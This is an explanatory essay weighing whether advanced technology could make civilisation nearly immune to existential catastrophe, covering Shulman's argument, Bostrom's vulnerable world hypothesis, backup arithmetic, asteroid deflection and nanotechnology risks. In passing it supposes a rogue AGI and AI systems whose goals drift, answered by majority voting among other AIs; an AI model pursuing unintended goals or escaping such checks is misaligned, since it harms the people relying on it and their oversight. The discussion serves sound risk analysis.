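# Would advanced technology make civilisation invulnerable to catastrophe?

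## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Civilisational invulnerability is a hypothetical condition in which a civilisation has almost no risk of being permanently destroyed in any given century. Several writers on the long-term future expect advanced technology to bring it about. They have in mind artificial intelligence, machines that assemble goods from molecules, and production cheap enough for a single town to make most of what it needs. They argue that a society with these tools could withstand almost any disaster, and that any group of survivors could rebuild quickly. Critics reply that the same tools would also arm attackers, give a few people control, and make everyone depend on the same components.

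The question comes from the study of existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. Small differences in the risk of such a catastrophe greatly change how long a civilisation can expect to last. If the risk is the same in every century, the expected number of centuries until catastrophe is one divided by that risk. A civilisation with a 1 per cent risk per century can expect to last about 10,000 years, and one with a one-in-a-million risk can expect to last about 100 million. Making civilisation invulnerable would therefore require far more than making it safer.

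### Seven reasons for expecting safety

Carl Shulman (2022), in *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'*, put the claim in its most explicit short form. Shulman is a researcher who writes on AI and existential risk, and he was replying to an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. The essay's author held that the risk of catastrophe will never settle at zero, because present threats linger, people keep creating new ones, and the barriers to dangerous technology keep falling. On the author's calculation humanity could expect another 8,200 years. Shulman thought it "quite likely" that the rate of extinction or existential catastrophe approaches zero within a few centuries, provided civilisation survives that long. The Forum's wiki entry on the subject, which Pablo created, reproduces his seven reasons. In plain words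 they are:

1. Wealth and technology make people immune to natural disasters of every kind.
2. Cheap sensors everywhere pick up a dangerous germ early, and physical barriers and sterilisation keep it from spreading.
3. Countries that stay out of a nuclear war can live through the nuclear winter that follows it, when smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail far from the fighting.
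4. Cheap local production shortens supply chains, so that industry can regrow after a disruption. Making things becomes more like copying a file.
5. Settlements in space mean that a disaster in one place leaves the others standing.
6. Aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues the aims people intended for it, blocks attacks by AI that does not, along with many other threats.
7. Advanced technology lets societies adopt a policy and keep it. AI police systems, for instance, could enforce a treaty against wars of mass destruction for billions of years, and the world will probably bounce around until it lands in some stable arrangement of this sort.

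When another reader asked for a figure, Shulman suggested a risk of about one in a million per century once civilisation reaches such a state. He left aside exotic possibilities, such as the world being a computer simulation that its operators might switch off. He put the chance of reaching that state at better than even. The claim is about a civilisation that has already survived the next few centuries, so a person can accept it and still think the present century is extremely dangerous.

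Most of the seven reasons describe defences against separate threats, and these defences cannot replace one another. Sterile barriers, for example, do nothing to prevent a nuclear war. Small risks from separate threats roughly add up, so a single threat that stays at 1 per cent per century keeps the total risk at 1 per cent or more, however well the other defences work. Only space settlement, aligned AI and stable policies are general enough to compensate if another defence fails, and much of the argument depends on those three.

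### The time of perils

The comment is a late version of an older idea, the "time of perils", a supposed limited period of high existential risk followed by permanently low risk. In *Pale blue dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) observed that the same technology brought the power to wipe out the species and the power to travel to other planets, both within a few centuries. He reckoned that somebody who landed on Earth at a random moment in its history would have less than one chance in 10 million of arriving in that interval. The phrase comes from a passage in which Sagan imagined the same story on many worlds. Intelligent creatures discover science and quickly build things that can alter a planet. Some of them set limits on what anyone may do and get through the time of perils, and the others perish.

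In *On What Matters*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (2011) similarly wrote of a "hinge of history". He thought that if people act wisely over the next few centuries, humanity will survive its most dangerous and decisive period, and its descendants could then spread through the galaxy. The two phrases differ slightly, since a hinge is a time of unusual influence over the future and a time of perils is one of unusual risk.

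Both men made safety depend on conduct. Sagan warned that a species which gathers power without wisdom will surely destroy itself. Shulman relies much more on equipment, and even the conduct he includes, under stable policies, is enforced by machines. His list thus proposes a mechanism for achieving the safety that the earlier writers mostly just hoped for. However, the philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the time of perils hypothesis still lacks good support.

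### Which shocks, and whose survival

Resistance is the ability to take a shock without losing essential functions, and recovery is the ability to rebuild those functions after losing them. A hospital resists a power cut if its generator keeps it running, and recovers from one if it loses power, moves its patients and reopens within the week. Disease barriers and a neutral country's ability to feed itself through a nuclear winter are forms of resistance. Local production mainly helps recovery, since it matters most when the old supply chains have gone. Space settlement doesn't restore the ruined place, but it keeps people alive elsewhere who might rebuild it. Aligned AI and enforced treaties mainly prevent the shock from happening, so showing that factories can regrow quickly would not be evidence that either of them works.

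Recovery matters so much because it affects how much worse extinction is than collapse, a large and lasting loss of population, production and organisation that leaves survivors. Thorstad opens his paper with Parfit's 1984 comparison of a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second many times worse, largely because it rules out all future lives. That difference depends on the remaining 1 per cent being able to rebuild. In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom (2002) made a related distinction between "endurable" risks, which people can recover from or learn to cope with, and "terminal" ones, which annihilate their targets or cripple them for good. He did not take recovery for granted, writing that humans thrown back to Stone Age conditions may or may not be more resilient to extinction than other animals.

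The cause of a shock matters as much as its size. An asteroid does not adapt to defences, so defenders can measure the danger and prepare for it. An attacker studies the defences, looks for gaps, and can try again after a failure. Accidents fall between the two, because nobody plans them but they come from human technology and can change as fast as it does.

Bostrom worried less about accidents with tiny self-copying machines than about their malicious use. Engineers who feared an accident could do without self-copying, or make the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in the wild. They could also keep the machines in sealed containers, or design them so that almost any mutation stops them working. But a person who wants a catastrophe will leave out all these precautions.

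The line between accident and attack blurs in practice. Bostrom pointed to the risk of accidental war from keeping large nuclear arsenals on hair-trigger alert, where weapons built deliberately could be used by mistake. He also gave an example of an accident that could help an attacker. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally produced a form of mousepox with 100 per cent mortality, and it killed half of even the vaccinated mice. They soon published the work in the open literature, where anyone with worse intentions could read it. So a safety record against accidents does not show much about safety against attack, and a record against natural hazards shows even less.

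A civilisation can last while many of the people in it die or lose their freedom. The nuclear winter argument covers only neutral parties, so a war could kill most of the population of the countries fighting it without counting against the claim. In Bostrom's scheme, a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade would be horrible but would still count as endurable for humanity, which could eventually recover, even though it could be terminal for the people it persecuted.

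Permanence makes this problem harder. A forum essay titled *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* describes a constitution that advanced AI could interpret and enforce indefinitely, as if American courts could consult James Madison and Alexander Hamilton in person. It also notes that death has until now limited how long any one set of values or rulers lasts. Such enforcement could preserve a tyranny as well as a constitution that protects its citizens, and the argument from stable policies doesn't require the stable arrangement to be good. A permanent tyranny could be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived, because Bostrom's definition includes any permanent and drastic curtailment of humanity's potential. Shulman joins extinction and existential catastrophe with a slash, but a policy that lowers the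 risk of extinction could raise the risk of a permanent tyranny.

### The technologies and their weak points

Technological maturity is the stage at which a civilisation has acquired nearly every capability that the laws of nature allow. Most tools would then be like the sewing needle, which another century of research would hardly improve. The concept matters for any promise of permanent safety because, as long as people keep inventing, a new weapon may defeat an old defence. People can be confident that a working defence will keep working only once the inventions have run out.

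Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. One such system could keep a firm's accounts, rewire its building and argue its case in court, for no more than people would charge for the same work. A satnav is not AGI because, although it may choose routes better than most drivers, it cannot do anything else. The argument from aligned AI relies on the number of AGIs as well as their skill. Shulman held that the Solar System could support trillions of AGIs for every human now alive, so a single rogue AGI would be vastly outnumbered. His reply works only if the other AGIs are trustworthy and whatever corrupted the rogue does not corrupt them too.

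Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way for machines to build objects by placing molecules in designed positions, much as a home printer places dots of ink according to a file. If this could be done with matter in general, a design file and some raw material might replace a long chain of factories. The hope is that local production could then regrow after a catastrophe. How fully it could regrow depends on closure, the share of its own parts, by mass or by number, that a production system can make. A desktop machine that prints its own frame but relies on bought chips may have high closure by mass, yet it still stops for good when the chips run out.

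Molecular manufacturing is also a clear case of dual use, meaning that it can be used for attack as well as for production or protection. Bostrom expected the mature technology to make possible self-copying robots the size of bacteria that feed on dirt or other organic matter and could destroy the living world. Governments can recognise a nuclear weapons programme by its rare isotopes and large, conspicuous plants, but building these robots would require neither. He also thought such robots would be considerably easier to develop than an effective defence against them. That is a judgement about the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to do harm compared with how hard it is to prevent it. Even technology that protects against natural disasters can be dual-use. As Thorstad notes, a technology that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it.

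A single point of failure is a component whose loss stops the whole system, such as the only router connecting a house to the internet. The usual remedy is a backup, but several backups can fail at once because they share a weakness, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, a torch and a radio that run on batteries from the same expired packet will both be dead in a power cut. Settlements on different planets would be good backups against an asteroid but poor ones against a fault in software that all of them run.

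The case against invulnerability has three parts. First, as dangerous tools become cheaper, more people gain the means to destroy on a large scale, and one success among millions of failures may be enough to cause a catastrophe. This worry is behind Bostrom's later vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some future invention could make devastation very likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. Second, close surveillance and strong enforcement might stop the attackers, but they concentrate control in a small group. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* observes that Bostrom's reasoning makes political liberty look dangerous and strict political control look better than most people had supposed. Whoever exercised that control might become a dominant institution, an organisation with uncontested military and economic power that uses AI to keep it. Third, the cheapest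 way to equip billions of people is to give them all the same chips, software and power supply, and then one fault can reach everyone. This danger is close to David Manheim's fragile world hypothesis, which holds that a more complex and interdependent civilisation becomes more fragile by default. These objections do not all call for the same remedy, because spreading control more widely would make a dominant institution less likely but could make a lone attacker harder to stop.

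## The argument from backups, shelter and independence from the sun

Advanced technology has its best chance against natural disasters, because they do not adapt to defences. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines whether AGI would let people build an institution that keeps the same goals for millions of years. Such an institution would have to survive every earthquake, eruption and impact in that time, so one section of the paper sets out the argument about natural disasters step by step.

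### Copies, rare disasters and stored energy

Software is easy to copy, so an institution with enough resources could keep its records and AI systems, along with supplies for rebuilding, at many sites across the Earth. If an earthquake destroyed one data centre, the institution would use the other sites to replace it. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy everything.

Worldwide natural catastrophes are rare. Forethought cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that natural hazards have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. The main hazards are asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, and natural pandemics. The paper sets pandemics aside because germs do not infect computers and "an AI civilization would not need to rely on humans for anything". Natural viruses evolve through copying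 errors in their DNA or RNA. Digital error correction can make copying errors extremely rare in computers, though a harmful computer virus might still conceivably arise by accident.

Asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions harm the whole planet mainly by throwing up enough dust to block sunlight for years, which kills plants and then the animals that eat them. Machines instead need electricity, which could come from nuclear reactors or from several years' worth of stored electrical or chemical energy. Stored energy would not help if an object were large enough to melt the Earth's surface. But the largest asteroid to strike in the last 100 million years, the one that killed the dinosaurs, did its worldwide damage mostly through the atmosphere.

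Forethought concludes that an AI civilisation could last at least millions of years. That would give it ample time to reach other solar systems before the changing Sun kills off complex life on Earth, one to two billion years from now. This conclusion assumes the society is well prepared, because shelters it could build but doesn't would give it no protection.

### The rate of natural catastrophe

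Ord's figure is a personal estimate. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that he warned readers not to treat his numbers as precise and meant them only to show the right order of magnitude. Taken at face value, 1 in 10,000 per century is a hundred times the one-in-a-million risk that Shulman expects from a mature civilisation, so rarity alone does not make civilisation invulnerable. To reach Shulman's figure, shelter or prevention would have to save it from at least 99 of every 100 natural disasters that would otherwise end it.

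The length of time humans have already survived gives a partly independent check. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) starts from the at least 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. If the yearly extinction rate is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000, a species would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 200,000 years, so the paper rules out rates that high with great confidence. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about 1 in 10, so the true rate is probably lower than that too. The paper also starts from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, which gives a likely upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year.

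Over a century, those limits come to roughly 1 in 140, 1 in 870 and 1 in 8,700. The last is close to Ord's estimate, but all three are upper limits, so the real risk could be far smaller. The method includes undiscovered hazards, which a list of known dangers would miss.

Only a species that has survived long enough to do science can study its own record, which could make extinction look less likely than it is. But if the extinction rate were very high, the few species that survived to do science would mostly have developed it unusually quickly, and so would have short histories. Human history is long, and in the simplest model by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, correcting for survivorship raises the upper limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two. The correction becomes large only if science needs a nearly fixed and very long time to develop, which they found implausible.

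The record covers only hazards that have stayed the same or become weaker, so it gives no guarantee about nuclear or biological war, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress. It also measures the survival of the species, which for most of that time lived by hunting and gathering. Small bands living off the land could get through an eruption that would wreck a society dependent on power grids and international trade. The risk researcher Seth Baum has similarly objected that the estimate leaves out how old hazards would interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation.

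### Finding and deflecting asteroids

Asteroids are a good test of whether technology can remove a natural hazard, because people have already started trying. Astronomers now know of more than 40,000 near-Earth asteroids. An impact by one over a kilometre across would have global effects, but the European Space Agency is confident that astronomers have found the vast majority of that size (*40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered*). heise online's *Planetary Defense* put the number found at 877. Models suggest that astronomers have found only about 30 per cent of those between 100 and 300 metres wide, any of which could devastate a region. The undiscovered asteroids of this size matter less to this argument, since a civilisation with sites on several continents could lose a region and carry on.

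Comets are harder, because they move faster and often arrive from the outer Solar System with little warning. NASA's NEO Surveyor space telescope, planned for launch in September 2027, should improve the search for both asteroids and comets, according to Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter*. It will detect their heat, so it can find dark objects and look closer to the Sun than ordinary telescopes can.

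NASA tested deflection on 26 September 2022, when its Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft of roughly half a tonne into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one, Didymos. *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact* (Thomas, Naidu and Scheirich, 2023) found that the collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit of nearly 12 hours by 33 minutes, give or take one. NASA would have counted a change of 73 seconds as a success, according to *В 2022 году человечество протаранило астероид*, a Russian-language news report by 24 Канал.

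If Dimorphos had only absorbed the spacecraft's momentum, its orbit would have shortened by only about 7 minutes. The rest of the push came from rock that the impact blasted off the surface, which drove the asteroid the other way, as a fired bullet makes a gun recoil. Cheng, Agrusa and Barbee (2023), in *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos*, calculated that the asteroid slowed by 2.7 millimetres per second and received between 2.2 and 4.9 times the spacecraft's momentum. The range is wide because nobody knew the asteroid's mass.

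A European spacecraft called Hera reached the two asteroids in November 2026 and should narrow that range. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* reports that researchers will spend six months studying the effects of the collision. According to 24 Канал, the first pictures surprisingly show a crater as wide as the asteroid itself. Modelling from 2024 had left open the possibility that such a loose pile of rocks might rearrange itself and show no clear crater. Engineers therefore can't predict from one successful impact how every asteroid will respond.

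A change of 2.7 millimetres per second also takes a long time to turn a hit into a miss. In a straight line, it shifts an asteroid about 850 kilometres in ten years, while the Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres. A push along the asteroid's path round the Sun can produce roughly three times that drift, but defenders would still need decades of warning, a much stronger push, or an asteroid that would only just hit.

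Mass grows with the cube of width, so larger asteroids are much harder to deflect. The astronomer David Jewitt, quoted in the Bulgarian news article *Как да спасим Земята от астероиди*, said that an asteroid ten times larger would need 1,000 probes like DART for the same small shift. Ten times the width of Dimorphos is about 1.5 kilometres. DART therefore worked on an asteroid of a size that could threaten a region, and deflecting one that could threaten the world would take far more effort. Astronomers have found nearly all of these larger asteroids, so decades of warning are a realistic hope.

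Even perfect asteroid defence would remove only a small part of natural risk. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a podcast page on Ord's book, puts the chance of a civilisation-threatening supervolcano in the next century at 100 times that of asteroids and comets combined. On that estimate, stopping every impact would cut the combined risk by about 1 per cent. The volcanic figure is very uncertain. Jonathan Rougier and colleagues suggested in 2018 that eruptions as large as Toba's, 74,000 years ago, happen between once in 60,000 years and once in 6 million. Volcanologists doubt that any single eruption could cause human extinction, but nobody has tested a way to stop one, so safety from volcanoes depends mostly on surviving the aftermath.

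### Food without normal sunlight

Stored energy would keep a computer running through years of darkness, but people would also need food. An adult needs about 100 watts of food energy on average. If crops grown under electric lamps turned 2 per cent of the electricity into food energy, each person would need 5 kilowatts of continuous power. Eight billion people would need 40 terawatts, more than ten times what the world's power stations now produce. Lamps might therefore feed the people in a shelter, but feeding the world this way would require a huge increase in electricity supply.

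Stockpiles have the same problem of scale. A person living on grain would eat about 220 kilograms a year, or 1.1 tonnes over five dark years. A refuge of 10,000 people would need 11,000 tonnes, which a group of large silos could hold. Feeding everyone would take nearly 9 billion tonnes, about three times the world's annual cereal harvest. A determined government could probably protect a small population this way long before any society could protect all its people.

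There are cheaper ways to make food without sunlight. David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce, engineers who study how to feed people after a global catastrophe, have proposed growing mushrooms on dead wood, raising edible bacteria on natural gas, and turning plant fibre into sugar. The chemistry and biology are plausible, but no country has had to feed itself this way. Unless somebody had built enough factories beforehand, production would have to expand while people were already going hungry.

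A nuclear winter would dim and cool the Earth without making it completely dark, so farming could continue in some places. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Russia and the United States have far fewer than 5 billion people between them, so most of those deaths would be in countries that took no part in the fighting. In 2019, a team led by Jon Reisner had predicted less soot and less damage from a regional war. Scientists still disagree about how much smoke burning cities would put into the upper atmosphere.

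Some neutral countries do much better than others. Australia does well in the model Xia and colleagues used, largely because it grows a lot of wheat, which colder weather there would harm only slightly or might even help. This supports Shulman's view that countries outside the war could survive the winter, at least for the best-placed ones. But their farms depend on fuel, fertiliser and machine parts, many of them imported, and Xia and colleagues expected hungry people from elsewhere to try to reach Australia and New Zealand. The evidence makes it plausible that enough people would survive to rebuild, though most of humanity could still die.

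With enough stored energy, an AI civilisation could survive a decade without sunlight in which every human starved. That would still be an existential catastrophe. An AI civilisation that set out to keep people alive would have to store food and medicine as well as electricity. It would also have to worry about pandemics, which were dismissed earlier because machines cannot catch them. The argument from stored energy is therefore much stronger for the survival of machines than of people.

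### What ten backups are worth

A simple formula shows how much protection the copies add. Suppose a civilisation has n sites, and any one of them is enough to rebuild from. During some period each site fails with probability p, independently of the others. There is also a probability q that one shared cause destroys them all. The chance of losing everything is then

q + (1 − q)pⁿ

The first part is the chance that the shared cause strikes. The second is the chance that it doesn't, but all n sites fail separately. With ten sites, p = 0.1 and q = 0, the chance that all of them fail is 0.1^10, or 1 in 10 billion. With q = 0.01, it is about 1 in 100.

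| Sites | Chance of losing all if q = 0 | Chance of losing all if q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.099% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00099% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00000001% |

In the right-hand column, nearly all the benefit comes from adding the second and third sites. After that, the shared cause accounts for almost all the remaining risk, and a thousand more sites would not bring the risk below 1 per cent. Once there are ten sites, halving q reduces the risk more than 50 million times as much as adding an eleventh.

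Repair makes separate failures even less of a threat. If each of ten sites has a 10 per cent chance of failing in a century but takes only a year to replace, separate failures destroy everything only if all ten happen within about a year of each other. The chance of that is negligible. But repair doesn't help against a shared cause that destroys all the sites at once, because no working site is left to rebuild the others.

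In the formula, the total can never be smaller than q, so for Shulman's one-in-a-million figure to hold, q would have to be one in a million or less per century. That might be achievable for natural hazards. If Ord's estimate is right and shelters work in 99 cases out of 100, the remaining risk is about one in a million.

A planner also has to allow for being wrong about independence. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her sites share a hidden flaw, and that such a flaw would have a 10 per cent chance of destroying them all. Her q is then at least 0.01. Nobody can test a set of backups often enough to confirm a failure rate of one in ten billion, so figures like that mostly reflect the assumption of independence.

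### Attackers and shared designs

The argument is strong against natural hazards. For most of them, it is reasonable to assume that disasters at different sites are independent. An earthquake in Chile does not make one in Turkey more likely, and engineers can choose sites with different geology and weather. When a natural hazard does affect the whole planet, engineers can work out roughly what it would do and prepare every site for it.

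An attacker can deliberately break the assumption that sites fail independently. Suppose he has a 10 per cent chance of getting into the first of ten sites, and learns enough from each success to have a 90 per cent chance at the next. His chance of taking all ten is then nearly 4 per cent, hundreds of millions of times what it would be if the sites failed independently. If the sites were identical and one method of attack worked on all of them, his chance would be 10 per cent. He may also wait until he is ready and then strike all the sites together, leaving no time for repair.

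Forethought's paper bases its optimism about natural disasters on backups and shelter, but it recognises that copying has limits. Error correction assumes that errors are independent, and if a meteor hits a computer, no way of storing data inside that computer will save it. Against deliberate attack, the paper relies mainly on surveillance by a dominant institution, whose loyal AI systems would watch anyone who might become dangerous. Its main remaining doubt about such attacks is cybersecurity, since a hack might cause worldwide damage in a centralised world that it would not cause in a more decentralised one.

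A common-cause failure can happen without an attacker. For example, one bad update to shared software could stop every site on the same day. Forethought suggests majority voting as a way to catch AI systems whose goals have drifted at random, but voting would not catch a fault that all the voters share, because they would give the same wrong answer.

The best remedy is usually more variety. Suppose ten sites share a design, and a fault in it has a 1 per cent chance of disabling them all. If five sites switched to a second design with an independent 1 per cent risk, the chance of losing all ten would fall from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000, without adding any sites. The gain would be smaller if both designs used chips from the same factory or code from the same library, because a single fault could then disable all ten sites.

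Variety has a drawback for an institution that wants to keep exactly the same goals everywhere, because different systems may interpret those goals differently. It could instead keep some identical copies offline, where a hacker or a faulty update could not easily reach them. But engineers would have to check regularly that those copies still worked and update them occasionally, and each visit could let a fault in.

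## Why destructive power in many hands could cancel the protection

Keeping ten backups can protect against almost any earthquake, but an attacker who learns from each break-in may destroy them all. A civilisation's safety therefore depends partly on how many people could mount such an attack. At present only a few governments can do global damage. Cheap local production and capable AI could give similar power to small groups, and perhaps to individuals.

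### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

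In his main example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make a nuclear bomb. In reality, after the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, physicists found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Today only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no private group has ever had one. If the easy method had worked, governments could not have kept it secret for long, because any inventive science student could have worked it out, and they could not have removed all the glass and metal from the world. Bostrom thinks hundreds of people would each have destroyed at least one city.

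The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this story. It holds that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. The world also has no dependable way to make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them too.

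"Easy nukes" is Bostrom's example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that a few people can devastate civilisation. The easier attacks are, the less destructive each one needs to be to do this. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But Bostrom doubts that civilisation would last more than a few years if the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions after a single release.

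Other vulnerabilities don't require anyone to have unusual motives. In a "safe first strike" (Type-2a), powerful actors have a good reason to cause the destruction. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each hide missiles in submarines, so neither could expect to strike first and escape retaliation. If some technology had made the submarines easy to track, fear of the other side's first strike could have pushed both towards war. In "worse global warming" (Type-2b), many people each do a little harm for ordinary reasons. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, everyday driving and farming might have led to 15 or 20°C of warming instead of about 3°C.

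A Type-0 vulnerability is an accident that nobody foresees. In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" example, a physics experiment starts a reaction that converts the whole Earth into an exotic form of matter. The estimated chance of this is close to zero, but such estimates can be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb yielded 15 because they had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium inside it would not react.

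Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. Even if true, it doesn't directly contradict Shulman. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, and humanity could recover from that. Shulman's stable policies, enforced by machines, would also be one way out of the semi-anarchic condition. The hypothesis instead challenges the more hopeful idea that better equipment alone will make people safe, without the greatly expanded policing and global governance that Bostrom thinks a vulnerable world would need.

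### Recipes for ruin

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen asks whether "recipes for ruin" exist. These would be simple instructions for causing immense destruction, easy to follow and very hard for governments to control. He uses the name Friendly World Hypothesis for the claim that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, which is roughly the opposite of Bostrom's view. He complains that most technology enthusiasts assume this claim without arguing for it.

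One argument for a friendly world is that natural processes would already have produced any recipe for ruin over billions of years. For example, if water could turn into a solid that spread on contact and froze the oceans, as in a novel by Kurt Vonnegut, it would have done so by now. Nielsen replies that molecules can be arranged in so many ways that only a tiny fraction have arisen by chance, while someone who understands the chemistry can go straight to the promising ones. The long natural record is therefore weak evidence about what a designer could do.

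To show how easily a destructive recipe could go unnoticed, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium sand, each grain sealed in a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Anyone who made a little oxygen and a strong spark could ignite the sand, and the fire would spread across the desert. The inhabitants would find the idea absurd until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, after which starting the fire would be easy. Nielsen made only basic checks of the chemistry, so the planet illustrates the idea but is not evidence that the Earth has a similar weakness.

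The example also shows that a recipe's danger depends on its surroundings. Fire is much less dangerous in a town with fire-resistant buildings and a fire brigade. Likewise, whether a germ can start a pandemic depends on how well people's immune systems already deal with it. A society can therefore make some recipes harmless without suppressing knowledge of them. But it can also make recipes more dangerous, and a world with the same small factory in every home might be more like the magnesium planet than Earth is now.

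### A machine that can make anything

Survivors of a collapse would need pumps, engines, fertiliser and medicines, and nobody can predict exactly which. The best machine for rebuilding would therefore be one that can make almost anything, including almost any weapon. Nobody has built such a machine, and this concern applies only if one can be built.

The manufacturer could program the machine to refuse dangerous designs. But if the machine had to check each design with a distant server, it would stop working when the network failed, which is when survivors would need it most. If it stored a list of forbidden designs internally, people with enough time and skill could try to remove the list. If the unlocked machine could copy itself, they would need to succeed only once.

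The scarcity of nuclear material offers some protection, because it is the main obstacle to building nuclear weapons. Energy is not the obstacle, since Nielsen estimates that the energy of a one-kiloton nuclear explosion would cost about $50,000 if bought as electricity. Molecular manufacturing would arrange atoms but not turn one element into another, so a town with such a machine would still lack plutonium. Biological weapons are made of common elements, so scarcity would not prevent people from making them.

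Bostrom's advice on biotechnology shows how much safety from attack can conflict with ease of recovery. He would prefer a few closely monitored companies to make DNA to order, so that the public could not buy synthesis machines. This would make production easier to monitor, but a town cut off from those companies would have no supply, and local production was meant to end that dependence.

Fast rebuilding could also bring the danger back. In the story of easy nukes, survivors would remember how the cities were destroyed, and people could make the bombs again as soon as they relearned how to make glass and electricity. If a weapon that small groups can make caused the first collapse, a civilisation that recovered in ten years instead of a thousand would face the same weapon 990 years sooner. Besides rebuilding its factories, it would need a new defence against that weapon.

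### Nanotechnology as a weapon and a shield

People have argued about this problem longest in the case of molecular manufacturing. K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), which made the technology famous, warned about machines that copy themselves. If each machine made a copy of itself every 1,000 seconds, one machine would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. A runaway swarm that consumed the living world came to be known as "grey goo". The general fear was already old, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the subject, lists writers who voiced it in every decade from the 1910s.

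Drexler's answer was an "active shield" of tiny machines that would patrol for dangerous replicators and destroy them, much as white blood cells destroy germs. He recognised that such a shield would have to cope with anything an intelligent enemy could design.

In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put mass destruction within reach of small groups who needed only knowledge, and that the technologies' ability to copy themselves would multiply the harm. He wanted people to give up some lines of research.

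Joy and others also objected that a nanotechnology immune system, or shield, would itself be dangerous, because it could attack the world it was built to protect, as a human immune system sometimes attacks the body. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* reports this objection but defends the idea, arguing that the shield would have to copy itself to keep up with increasingly sophisticated attackers. The defence would therefore spread self-copying machines around the world, though these are the kind of machine it is meant to guard against. In Nanotechnology Now (2004), a writer who had published a book called *Nano* described Drexler's shield as "seemingly suicidal". He admitted that he had long been unable to suggest anything better, and he called his own eventual proposal insane in its own way.

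In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated how fast grey goo could spread. Replicators would release heat as they took living matter apart and rebuilt it as machines, and faster ones would be hotter and easier to detect. He estimated that replicators slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, roughly the warming he thought climatologists would notice at once, would need about 20 months to consume all life. This is reassuring about a secret attack on the whole biosphere, provided somebody is watching and has a defence ready. Weapons aimed at particular cities or people would be harder to detect this way, because they would need to consume little living matter and so would release little heat.

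In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that nobody needs free-roaming replicators. A desktop factory could make products, including parts for more factories, while fixed in place. Like the precautions Bostrom listed, this design guards against accidents much better than against attacks. Phoenix and Drexler expected other weapons to be easier to build than grey goo and more attractive to investors. The debate therefore made one dramatic accident look avoidable but did not resolve the problem of an arms race.

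### A million people with the means

A short calculation shows why the number of attackers matters so much. Suppose N people or groups have the means to cause a catastrophe, and each has a chance p of doing so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a million holders of destructive power each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be about 63 per cent. The average would be one catastrophe a year, but some years would have none and others several.

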